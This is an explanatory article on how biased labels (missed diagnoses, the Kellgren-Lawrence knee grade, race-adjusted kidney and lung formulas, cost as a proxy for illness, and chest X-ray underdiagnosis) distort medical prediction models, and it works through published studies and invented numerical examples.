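Jeong and colleagues also trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test. They trained one version on recorded diagnoses and another on the enrolment blood tests, using the same inputs for both. When each model picked the 10% of these people it rated most at risk, the version trained on records found 26% fewer diabetes cases, 23% fewer kidney cases and 29% fewer anaemia cases than the version trained on blood tests. For anaemia, it found 65 cases per 1,000 tests instead of 92. Random testing would have found about 30.

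Some of this loss comes from the choice of people used for training, not from the label. The records model was trained on everyone, while the blood-test model was trained only on people without a diagnosis, who are the people it would later have to rank. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same people as the records model, with the missed cases added to the recorded ones. The records model found 8% to 20% fewer cases than that model. The result also depended on the type of model, since a simpler one showed no loss for kidney disease until Jeong and colleagues removed some of its inputs.

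For anaemia, the blood-test model mainly helped white participants. The share of their unrecorded cases that it found rose from 18% to 28%, while the share for non-white participants barely changed (55% and 58%). For diabetes, the share for non-white participants rose from 32% to 89%. But the model achieved this by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range.

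Part of that gain may come from the test itself. The blood-sugar marker, HbA1c, can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Testing everybody removes the doctor's decision about whom to test, but the test can still be biased.

Developers often check a model against diagnoses made later, but missing records can distort this check too. Jeong and colleagues trained four versions of an anaemia model on different labels. The version that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years had learned who would be diagnosed, and it was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

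UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British population, so the shares of cases missed may differ elsewhere. Few hospitals could test everyone, so statistical methods such as the one Chang and Wiens propose try to make up for missing tests by estimating how likely each untested patient is to be ill. These methods rely on assumptions about how doctors choose whom to test, which a developer could check if even a small group were tested regardless of symptoms.

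## Severity scales and formulas set by experts

Even when every patient has the same test, someone has to turn the result into a label, usually with a scale or formula that other experts designed. A radiologist can grade an X-ray carefully, without knowing the patient's race, and still record a biased label if the scale works better for one group of patients than another.

Suppose a scale for knee damage counts only bony spurs, which grow at the edges of a damaged joint. A hospital sees 100 Black and 100 white patients with equally severe damage, but 50 of the Black patients and 20 of the white patients have lost cartilage without growing spurs. A radiologist who applies the scale perfectly will record severe disease in 50 Black and 80 white patients. A second reading can catch a radiologist's mistakes, but it would not expose this bias, because a second radiologist using the same scale would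 give the same grades.

### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

The usual scale for grading knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down, dates from 1957. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, trace it to the British doctors Kellgren and Lawrence, who wanted a common standard because observers disagreed widely about arthritis on X-rays. It runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). In one common version, grade 2 requires definite bone spurs, grade 3 adds definite narrowing of the gap between the bones, and grade 4 requires large spurs, marked narrowing and deformed bone ends.

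Kellgren and Lawrence checked the scale on 510 X-rays of eight different joints, taken from 85 people aged 55 to 64 in an urban population. Kohn and colleagues do not give their race, but in 1950s Britain nearly all of them would have been white. A large American study that used the scale in 1987 had no Black or Hispanic participants.

A scale's narrow origin is a reason to check whether it fits Black patients worse, but does not prove that it does. Some of the grade's gaps could affect patients of any race. It has no level for a narrowed joint without spurs, and it does not cover arthritis behind the kneecap. Even in England, it is only a moderate guide to symptoms. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* tested it on 359 people in their seventies from Hertfordshire, and experts' grades predicted pain and poor function with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

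The Kellgren–Lawrence grade still affects treatment, because some American insurers want it on file before they approve a knee replacement. It is also a popular label for training neural networks, and a network that reproduces the grade exactly will miss whatever the grade misses. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* calls the grade the gold standard but reports that agreement between readers ranges from 0.56 to 0.80 across studies (1 is perfect).

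### Training a network on pain instead

Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white Americans with the same severity grade. Their knees might have painful damage that the grade misses, or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, might make the same damage hurt more. Surgery and physiotherapy make sense in the first case, and psychological or social support in the second.

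In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tried to separate the two explanations. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 people and included X-rays, radiologists' grades and each person's own pain score for each knee, from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). Black participants scored 10.6 points worse than the others, 97% of whom were white.

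The team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people to predict the pain score from the image alone. To steer it towards medically meaningful features, they also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, such as spurs, as a secondary task. They then tested it on the 1,295 people they had set aside.

To measure how much of the racial gap each measure of severity accounted for, they fitted

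pain = *a* + *b*·*R* + *c*·*S*,

where *R* is 1 for Black participants and 0 for others, and *S* is severity. Without *S*, the gap *b* is 10.6 points. With the radiologists' grade as *S*, it falls to 9.7, so the grade accounts for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). With the network's score as *S*, it falls to 6.1, which is 43% (33% to 56%).

The grade affects who can expect surgery, so the team simulated a different rule for knee replacement. Under the first rule, a knee qualified if it was in severe pain and had a grade of 3 or 4. The second rule replaced the grade with the network's score, using cut-offs that put the same number of knees in the severe category. The share of Black participants' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

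This simulation does not show that twice as many Black patients should have surgery. The team called it speculative because they could not see how surgeons made their decisions, and because formal guidelines require only some visible damage. But the treatment participants received is consistent with doctors managing Black patients' knee pain without repairing the joint. Black participants had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids. In emergency departments, by contrast, Black patients get fewer opioids.

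### Beer and refried beans

Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, concluded from the result that "the pain is in the knee" (Stanford HAI, *A Better Measuring Stick*, 2021). He argued that if the pain were not there, even AI would fail to find it.

This argument assumes that a network can learn only about the knee from a knee X-ray. Hill, Koback and Schilling tested that assumption in 2024 on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, they trained models that predicted with surprising accuracy whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The models were using shortcuts, which are patterns in the images that correlate with the answer but have no medical connection to it, such as differences between X-ray machines or markers left by a clinic. When the researchers removed one shortcut,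 the models tended to learn another.

An obvious shortcut for a model predicting pain is to recognise which clinical centre took the X-ray. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the centre from X-rays in this collection, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients and their outcomes also differed between centres.

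An invented example shows how this could produce a result like Pierson's. Clinic A has 50 Black and 50 white patients, who all score 75 for pain. Clinic B has 10 Black and 90 white patients, who all score 90. Black patients average 77.5 and white patients 84.6, a gap of about 7 points. A network that recognised only the clinic would predict every score correctly and account for the whole gap without having learned anything about knees. Testing it on new patients from the same two clinics would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut would work for them too.

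Race itself is another possible shortcut. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The AUC was 0.91 for hands, 0.92 for necks and 0.97 or more for most chest models. They did not test knees, but there is little reason to expect a different result. If a network can tell that a patient is Black, and Black patients report more pain, it can lower the patient's predicted score because of race alone.

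A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) makes this point about chest X-rays and describes research in which diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a baseline model trained on ordinary photographs. But *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that race and sex could act as shortcuts when a model learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The risk of such shortcuts seems higher for knee pain than for most diagnoses because race and the label are so strongly linked in the training data.

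### How much of the result survives

Pierson's team anticipated much of this objection. Their best answer to the clinic shortcut was to train the network at four of the study's five sites and test it at the fifth, repeating this for each site. This prevented the network from using what it had learned about one clinic's machines to predict pain at another. It still accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. The drop from 43% may come partly from losing shortcuts and partly from having less training data.

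Their check for race is less convincing. The network's score still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the grade did, both among Black participants and among the others. These results rule out a network that detects only race, but one that detects both damage and race would also pass both checks, and the racial part of its score would help shrink the gap.

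The team ran an experiment for another purpose that provides a better test. They retrained the network without the Black participants and compared it with five networks trained on mixed groups of the same size. On average, the mixed networks accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the network trained without Black participants accounted for 2.3 times as much. Since the grade accounted for 9% of the gap, these ratios come to roughly 44% and 21%.

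The team concluded that diverse training data helped the network learn features that matter for Black patients. That may be right, but a network trained without Black patients also cannot learn to use race as a shortcut for predicting pain, because it never sees that Black patients report more of it. Both explanations therefore predict the drop. The 21% is the part that a race shortcut cannot explain.

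| Measure of severity | Share of the racial pain gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | 9% |
| Network, full training data | 43% |
| Network, tested at clinics it had not seen | 31% |
| Network, trained without Black patients | about 21% |

No reported test combined the last two safeguards. Networks could also use shortcuts that work among white patients and at every clinic, such as signs of body weight, although Pierson's network outperformed the grade within each weight group.

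About a fifth of the observations also had an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays miss. Radiologists' readings of those scans predicted pain moderately well but accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the network's analysis of the X-rays. This complicates the claim that the pain is in the knee. Either the MRI scales also miss whatever hurts Black patients more, or some of what the network detects is not damage.

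The network also predicts any one person's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, and the grade explained 10%. Guessing the average score for everybody would typically be wrong by about 16 points. Using the grade would reduce that error to about 15.4 points, and using the network to about 14.8. A weak predictor can still account for a large part of a difference between group averages because individual errors cancel out in an average, but those errors remain when a surgeon decides about one knee.

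Pain scores are noisy, which is part of the trouble. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a similar network on the same collection and explained 14% of the variation. They note that a person's score has to change by at least 20 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error. They were optimistic, partly because their network flagged 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But they did not report how many painless grade-0 knees it flagged, and at a similar threshold across all grades, it wrongly flagged 39% of knees without that much pain. Two of the four researchers published the beer and beans result a year later.

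Pierson's team asked for a test on independent data, but nobody appears to have published one. Price, Adleberg and colleagues (2024), in *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset*, have since released X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta. Average knee pain was 4.7 out of 10 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients, so the dataset could be used to study the gap. However, its Kellgren-Lawrence grades come from another network trained to imitate human graders, which matched them 76% of the time on a different dataset. A fair comparison would need radiologists to grade at least some of the images.

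On the evidence so far, the standard grade probably misses some painful damage, and more of it in Black patients. The size of that bias is uncertain. Much of the gap may come from outside the knee, or from damage that neither X-rays nor current scales detect.

### Race in the kidney formula

With the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, nobody intended race to matter. Experts added race on purpose to the formula for kidney function. Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. The equation that most American laboratories came to use was published in 2009 by the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group. For a man with a creatinine level *c* above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

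rate = 141 × (*c* / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

The multiplier for Black patients in the kidney filtration formula came from studies that measured filtration directly. In those studies, Black participants filtered about 16% more blood, on average, than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Experts attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, with little evidence, and laboratories applied the multiplier to every patient recorded as Black, regardless of build.

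In 2021 the same group published an equation without race, and a task force of American kidney specialists recommended it:

rate = 142 × (*c* / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The table applies both equations to a 60-year-old man. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. In the United States, a patient can start to build up time on the transplant waiting list at a rate of 20 or less.

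| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, white man | 2009 equation, Black man | 2021 equation, either man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| 3.3 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| 3.5 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The old equation classified a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL as healthy and a white man with the same result as ill. At 3.5, only the white man qualified for the kidney transplant waiting list. The new equation classifies both men the same way in each case, but it disadvantages some patients. At 3.3, the white man no longer qualifies for the list, although his kidneys have not changed.

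From January 2023, American kidney transplant programmes had to identify Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 had gained an average of about two years, according to the Associated Press. A lower estimate of kidney function can also disadvantage patients, because it leads doctors to reduce the dose of some drugs or avoid them, and to turn away potential kidney donors.

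Researchers can measure a patient's true filtration rate, unlike their pain, by injecting a substance and timing how fast it leaves the blood. When the group checked its equations this way, the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' rates by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' rates by 0.5. The 2021 equation underestimated Black patients' rates by 3.6 and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. The difference between the errors for Black patients and other patients therefore grew from about 3 units to 7.5 and changed direction.

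By the definition of label bias used here, removing race made the estimate of filtration more biased. The choice is still defensible because the old error delayed care for Black patients, who have far higher rates of kidney failure, and a formula that treats race as a fact about the body will be wrong for many individuals. An equation that leaves out race and adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, had smaller errors and a smaller difference between the groups, which avoids much of the trade-off for patients who have both tests.

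### Race in lung norms

A spirometer records how many litres of air a patient blows out, and this measurement is not in dispute. Software then compares it with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The widely used 2012 norms from the Global Lung Function Initiative also took race into account, and set lower expected volumes for Black patients.

Suppose the expected volume is 3.5 litres for a white man and 3.0 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and a clinic counts anything below 80% of the expected volume as impaired. If both men blow 2.5 litres, the white man reaches 71% and counts as impaired, while the Black man reaches 83% and counts as normal. With a shared norm of 3.25 litres, both reach 77% and count as impaired. The shared norm would also change a white man who blows 2.7 litres from impaired to normal, because his result rises from 77% to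 83%.

The Global Lung Function Initiative published norms for lung function without race in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them the next year. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States fully switched to these norms. Diagnoses of one type of impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Black applicants could also find it harder to get jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting, and surgeons might judge more Black patients with lung cancer too weak for an operation.

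Diao's team found that the old and new norms predicted symptoms, use of health care and death about equally well, so patients' outcomes cannot be used to decide which is right. The disagreement is partly about why Black Americans' lung volumes are smaller on average. A separate norm would avoid false diagnoses if body proportions were the whole reason, but if pollution or poverty in childhood is part of it, a separate norm counts the resulting harm as normal.

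A developer whose records span the change in norms could see the recorded rate of one lung disease more than double among Black patients even though their lungs had not changed. Recalculating every label from the stored measurements in litres with one set of norms would remove the jump, though the developer would still have to choose which set. A pain score that a nurse has overwritten cannot be recalculated this way.

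## What a prediction model learns from biased labels

A prediction model learns from a clinician's mistakes in the same way as from facts about the patient, so its predictions reproduce any error that follows a pattern in its inputs.

In a hypothetical example, a health system has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group have the same disease. Clinicians diagnose it in 180 of the ill white patients, 140 of the ill Black patients and nobody without the disease. A developer trains a model on these diagnoses to estimate each patient's risk. The model's estimates depend on whether its inputs indicate a patient's race.

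| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
| Risk according to the recorded diagnoses | 18% | 14% |
| Average score if the model can recognise race | 18% | 14% |
| Average score if the model cannot recognise race | 16% | 16% |

A hospital will usually check for racial bias by comparing the scores with the recorded diagnoses in each group. The model that recognises race passes this check perfectly, but the model that cannot recognise race fails it because its scores look two points too low for white patients and two points too high for Black patients. The hospital would therefore keep the model that copied the clinicians' errors and reject the one that gave equal scores to equally ill groups. A larger test set would not help, because it would contain the same errors.

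Both models estimate risk incorrectly. The one that cannot identify race underestimates everyone's risk by four points, so its scores for white patients are less accurate than the other model's.

### Subgroup separability

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use the term subgroup separability for how easily a model can tell from its inputs which group a patient belongs to. They write the prediction as a weighted average:

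p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *x*, *a*) · p(*a* | *x*).

Here *x* is the image or other input, *y* is the label, *a* is the group, and the sum runs over the groups. The last term, p(*a* | *x*), is the probability that a patient with this input belongs to group *a*. In the invented example, if the input makes it certain that a patient is Black, the model predicts 14% on average. If the probability is 75%, it predicts 15% (0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 18), and if it is 50%, it predicts 16%. This can happen even if the developer does not supply race.

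How well models can separate patient groups varies a lot between kinds of medical image. When Jones and Glocker trained models to identify these groups, the AUC was 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina, 0.89 for lighter or darker skin from photographs of skin disease, and 0.94 and 0.95 for white or non-white race from chest X-rays in two databases.

They then tested whether separability determines how much damage label bias does. For each of 11 combinations of database and patient characteristic, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the originals. Where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as separability rose,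 while the other group was mostly unharmed.

When a model cannot tell the groups apart, the mislabelled patients benefit from everyone else's correct labels, and they benefit more if they are a small minority. If the invented example had only 100 Black patients, 14 of them diagnosed, a model that could not recognise race would predict 17.6% for everyone (194 / 1,100).

The experiment simulated missed diagnoses at random, but clinicians' misses are not random, and the "original" labels probably already contained errors. Still, the results suggest that racial label bias is more dangerous in chest X-rays than in retinal photographs, if race is as hard to detect in the retina as sex is.

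Label bias can also make groups easier to tell apart in a model's internal features. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found this effect in models that learn to outline objects in pictures when they altered the training outlines for one group. Encoding the group is more useful to a model when the labels follow a different rule for each group.

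### Choosing a cut-off with biased labels

A hospital needs a cut-off to act on a score, and developers usually choose it using records they have set aside. If those records contain biased labels, the cut-off can be wrong even when the model ranks patients well.

Suppose a model for the invented health system ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and the hospital will accept false alarms in 2% of healthy patients. With correct labels, the developer could set a cut-off that flagged all 400 ill patients and 32 healthy ones. With the clinicians' labels, 1,680 patients count as healthy, so the developer can allow 34 false alarms. But 80 of those 1,680 are ill and have high scores, so the developer has to raise the cut-off until it flags only 34 of those 80. If the undiagnosed patients' scores are like those of other ill patients, the model will then find about 170 of the 400 ill patients.

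Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a similar effect in mammograms. They trained models to classify breast tissue as dense or not dense. They compared groups defined by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense. They set each cut-off to flag 10% of the validation images labelled not dense.

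The table gives the true positive rate, the share of truly dense images that the model found, for the group with the altered labels.

| Group with altered labels | Share of all images | No altered labels | Cut-off set on correct labels | Cut-off set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE scanners | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm scanners | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

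The collapse for Hologic follows from the number of altered labels. Relabelling 30% of its 76,720 images in that category adds about 23,000 dense images to the group labelled not dense, roughly a fifth of that group. A 10% false-alarm allowance covers only about 12,000 images. Even an otherwise perfect model would therefore have to reject about half of the relabelled images, and it cannot do so without also rejecting similar images whose labels are correct.

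The GE and Fujifilm rows are closer to the usual situation of Black patients in American data, since these groups are minorities that a model can distinguish. Correcting the labels used to set the cut-off would recover little for them, because most of the damage happened in training. But these groups are scanners and the errors are simulated, so the sizes of the effects may be different for racial groups.

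### Cost as a label for illness

In the best-documented case of a biased label in a working medical algorithm, the label was the cost of patients' care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year.

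The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration for the programme, and the system prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

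The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the tool was well calibrated for that cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and white patients' costs averaged $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed that they were sicker.

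Black patients made up 17.7% of patients scoring above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated what that share would be if equal scores meant equal health. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and white patients at the line were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict, so this figure doesn't show what a corrected algorithm would do, although people often quote it that way.

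### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Black patients in the study cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540) because they were sicker. But they cost $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses.

A cost appears in the claims only if a patient reaches a clinic, a clinician decides to do something, and someone bills for it. Each of these steps can differ by race. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may still lack transport, child care or time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, partly because of past abuses, and doctors may judge them differently. If a doctor doubts a patient's pain and so doesn't order a scan, a model that predicts cost will rate that patient as healthier.

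Black patients also had lower costs from surgery and specialists and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a pattern of delayed care. The data cannot show how much of the $1,801 difference comes from clinicians' bias, how much from access and how much from patients' choices, but all three bias the label in the same direction.

Leaving out race did not protect Black patients, because the other inputs contained the same history of lower spending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on everything available and the other on patients' current health alone, without past costs or demographics. The simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses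 the next year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

They also prove that removing an input from a model trained on a biased label improves its predictions of the true state if, given the other inputs, that input has opposite relationships with the label and the true state. In the linear case, removal also helps if the input has no relationship with the true state. Race in the invented health system is such an input, since it affects diagnosis but not disease. The model that recognises race is wrong by 2 points for white patients and 6 for Black patients, so its average squared error is 20 (the mean of 4 and 36). The model that cannot recognise race is wrong by 4 points for both groups, so its average squared error is 16.

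Removing race from a model can do harm when the errors are in the inputs instead of the label. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a case in which records of family history of disease were less complete for Black patients. A model given race was better calibrated than one without it. It also put 74.4% of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk, compared with 66.1% for the model without race.

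### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, each to predict a different label, and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
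| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for. A health system that mainly wants to save money might prefer to predict avoidable cost, since these programmes work largely by preventing emergencies. The illness label also counts only diagnosed conditions, so untested patients look healthy.

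The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and also found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic illnesses. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

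Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias is fixable. It was fixable here because the hospital's records contained a better label than cost.

### Cost prediction since 2019

The manufacturer and the researchers planned to use the new label in a future version of the tool, but the 2019 paper does not report a rollout. *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers also offered other developers free help.

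Some models still use cost as their target. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe predicting future expenses as a common way to choose patients for these programmes, but they cite the 2019 study for this, so it is weak evidence about current practice. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid, is a more direct example. It predicts cost and checks for racial bias partly by comparing predicted with observed cost in each group, a check that the tool Obermeyer's team examined would have passed.

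### The chest X-ray dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, set off a long argument about what such checks can show. They trained models on 707,626 X-rays from three public collections. For each group, they measured how often the model classed patients with a recorded disease as having "no finding", meaning no disease. In the Boston collection, the only one that recorded race, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients. It was also higher for women, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid.

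Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. They took this as evidence that the models were selectively classing these groups as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. They warned that labels from clinical records may already contain doctors' underdiagnosis, which the models could then amplify. The study's labels came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group.

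Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that other differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford collection, 21% of X-rays from Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 15% from white women of that age and 7% from white women over 40. If healthy X-rays are more common in a group, its members will tend to get higher "no finding" scores. A single cut-off for everyone then misses more disease in that group and raises fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct. (The 21% could itself be partly a result of underdiagnosis, which the counts cannot reveal.)

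Coots and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening. With the same risk cut-off for everyone, the model they examined misses 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10% of Black people with it, because Hispanic people generally have lower estimated risks. A gap in missed cases therefore does not by itself show that a model is biased.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that Seyyed-Kalantari's team had tested the models on labels that might have the same bias as the training labels. In the invented health system, a perfect model would flag all 200 ill patients in each group. Measured against the clinicians' diagnoses, it would appear to raise false alarms for 20 of 820 white patients (2.4%) and 60 of 860 Black patients (7.0%), and an auditor would call it biased. A model that reproduced the diagnoses exactly would appear to make no errors, while missing 20 ill white patients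 and 60 ill Black patients. Because the training and test labels came from the same collection, if the test labels were accurate enough to reveal underdiagnosis, the training labels would be too accurate to have caused it.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticised the study in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. The original team published a reply to Bernhardt and colleagues.

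*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included two of the original researchers, provided some of the missing evidence. At a fixed cut-off, their model also missed more disease and raised fewer false alarms in Black patients than in white patients, but its AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results fit Bernhardt's explanation that a single cut-off has different effects on groups with different scores. They do not show that the labels are right, because the model that reproduced the clinicians' errors in the invented example was also well calibrated.

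Zhang's team then had a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding". The software had been unreliable for this label in earlier tests, scoring only 54% on the Boston data, where 100% means no missed or false labels. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, although label errors may explain some of the model's poor performance in the oldest patients. This makes software error a less likely cause of the racial gap. But the radiologist read reports, not X-rays, so the check could not show whether the original radiologists had overlooked disease more often in Black patients.

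Label errors are common in these collections, whether or not they differ by race. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found further evidence of them, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that deep networks easily learn to repeat them. The models that Seyyed-Kalantari's team tested did miss more recorded disease in some groups than in others. Differences in age and disease rates probably explain part of that gap, but nobody has established how much comes from radiologists' errors.

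Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used the same measure on the Boston collection and found a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Correcting a model at one hospital may not correct it for others. MIT describes research in which developers reduced the gaps, but they reappeared when the models were applied to patients from other hospitals.

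### When predictions shape the next labels

Once a hospital acts on a model's scores, those scores can affect the records that train the next model. Suppose the invented health system now examines only patients above a certain score, which excludes 20 of the 200 ill Black patients but none of the ill white patients. Clinicians still recognise illness in 90% of the ill white patients they examine and 70% of the ill Black patients. They record 180 white patients as ill, as before, but only 126 Black patients (70% of the 180 examined).

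If the next model can recognise race, it will estimate Black patients' average risk at 12.6%, although the true figure is still 20%. It will pass the usual check because its predictions have fallen along with the records. If clinicians then stopped making mistakes, they would record 200 white cases and 180 Black cases, missing the other 20 Black cases because nobody examines those patients. The loop can therefore preserve a gap in recorded cases after the original bias has gone.

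Police records carry the same risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If police patrol where a model predicts arrests, the next year's arrests will tend to confirm the prediction.

There is less evidence of such a loop in health care, though parts of it exist. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the care programme were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores. They interpret the difference as doctors correcting a small part of the algorithm's bias, but it could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. So enrolment largely followed the scores, whatever the doctors knew about their patients.

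The effect on the next year's label is harder to predict. These programmes tend to raise spending on primary care and home help, which would make enrolled patients look needier to a model that predicts cost. They also aim to prevent hospital stays, which would make the same patients look healthier. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, so any feedback from enrolment in this programme to later labels was probably weak.

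Predictions can influence labels more directly when clinicians see them before writing the label. In Groh's skin disease experiment, doctors revised their diagnoses after seeing a model's suggestions, which improved accuracy overall but widened the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin. A hospital would record the revised diagnosis as the doctor's own, and unless it also stored the suggestion, the developer of the next model could not tell which labels an earlier model had influenced.

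## Racial bias in language models that give medical advice

The prediction models described so far learn from a column of recorded answers, whereas a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of writing, then adjust it to favour answers that people rate highly. Clinicians' judgements can influence it at both stages. The text includes medical articles and sometimes patients' notes, and doctors rate models' answers and write the scoring guides that developers use to train and test them. A hospital's model also processes a patient's notes when a doctor asks it about that patient.

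### Negative descriptions in patients' notes

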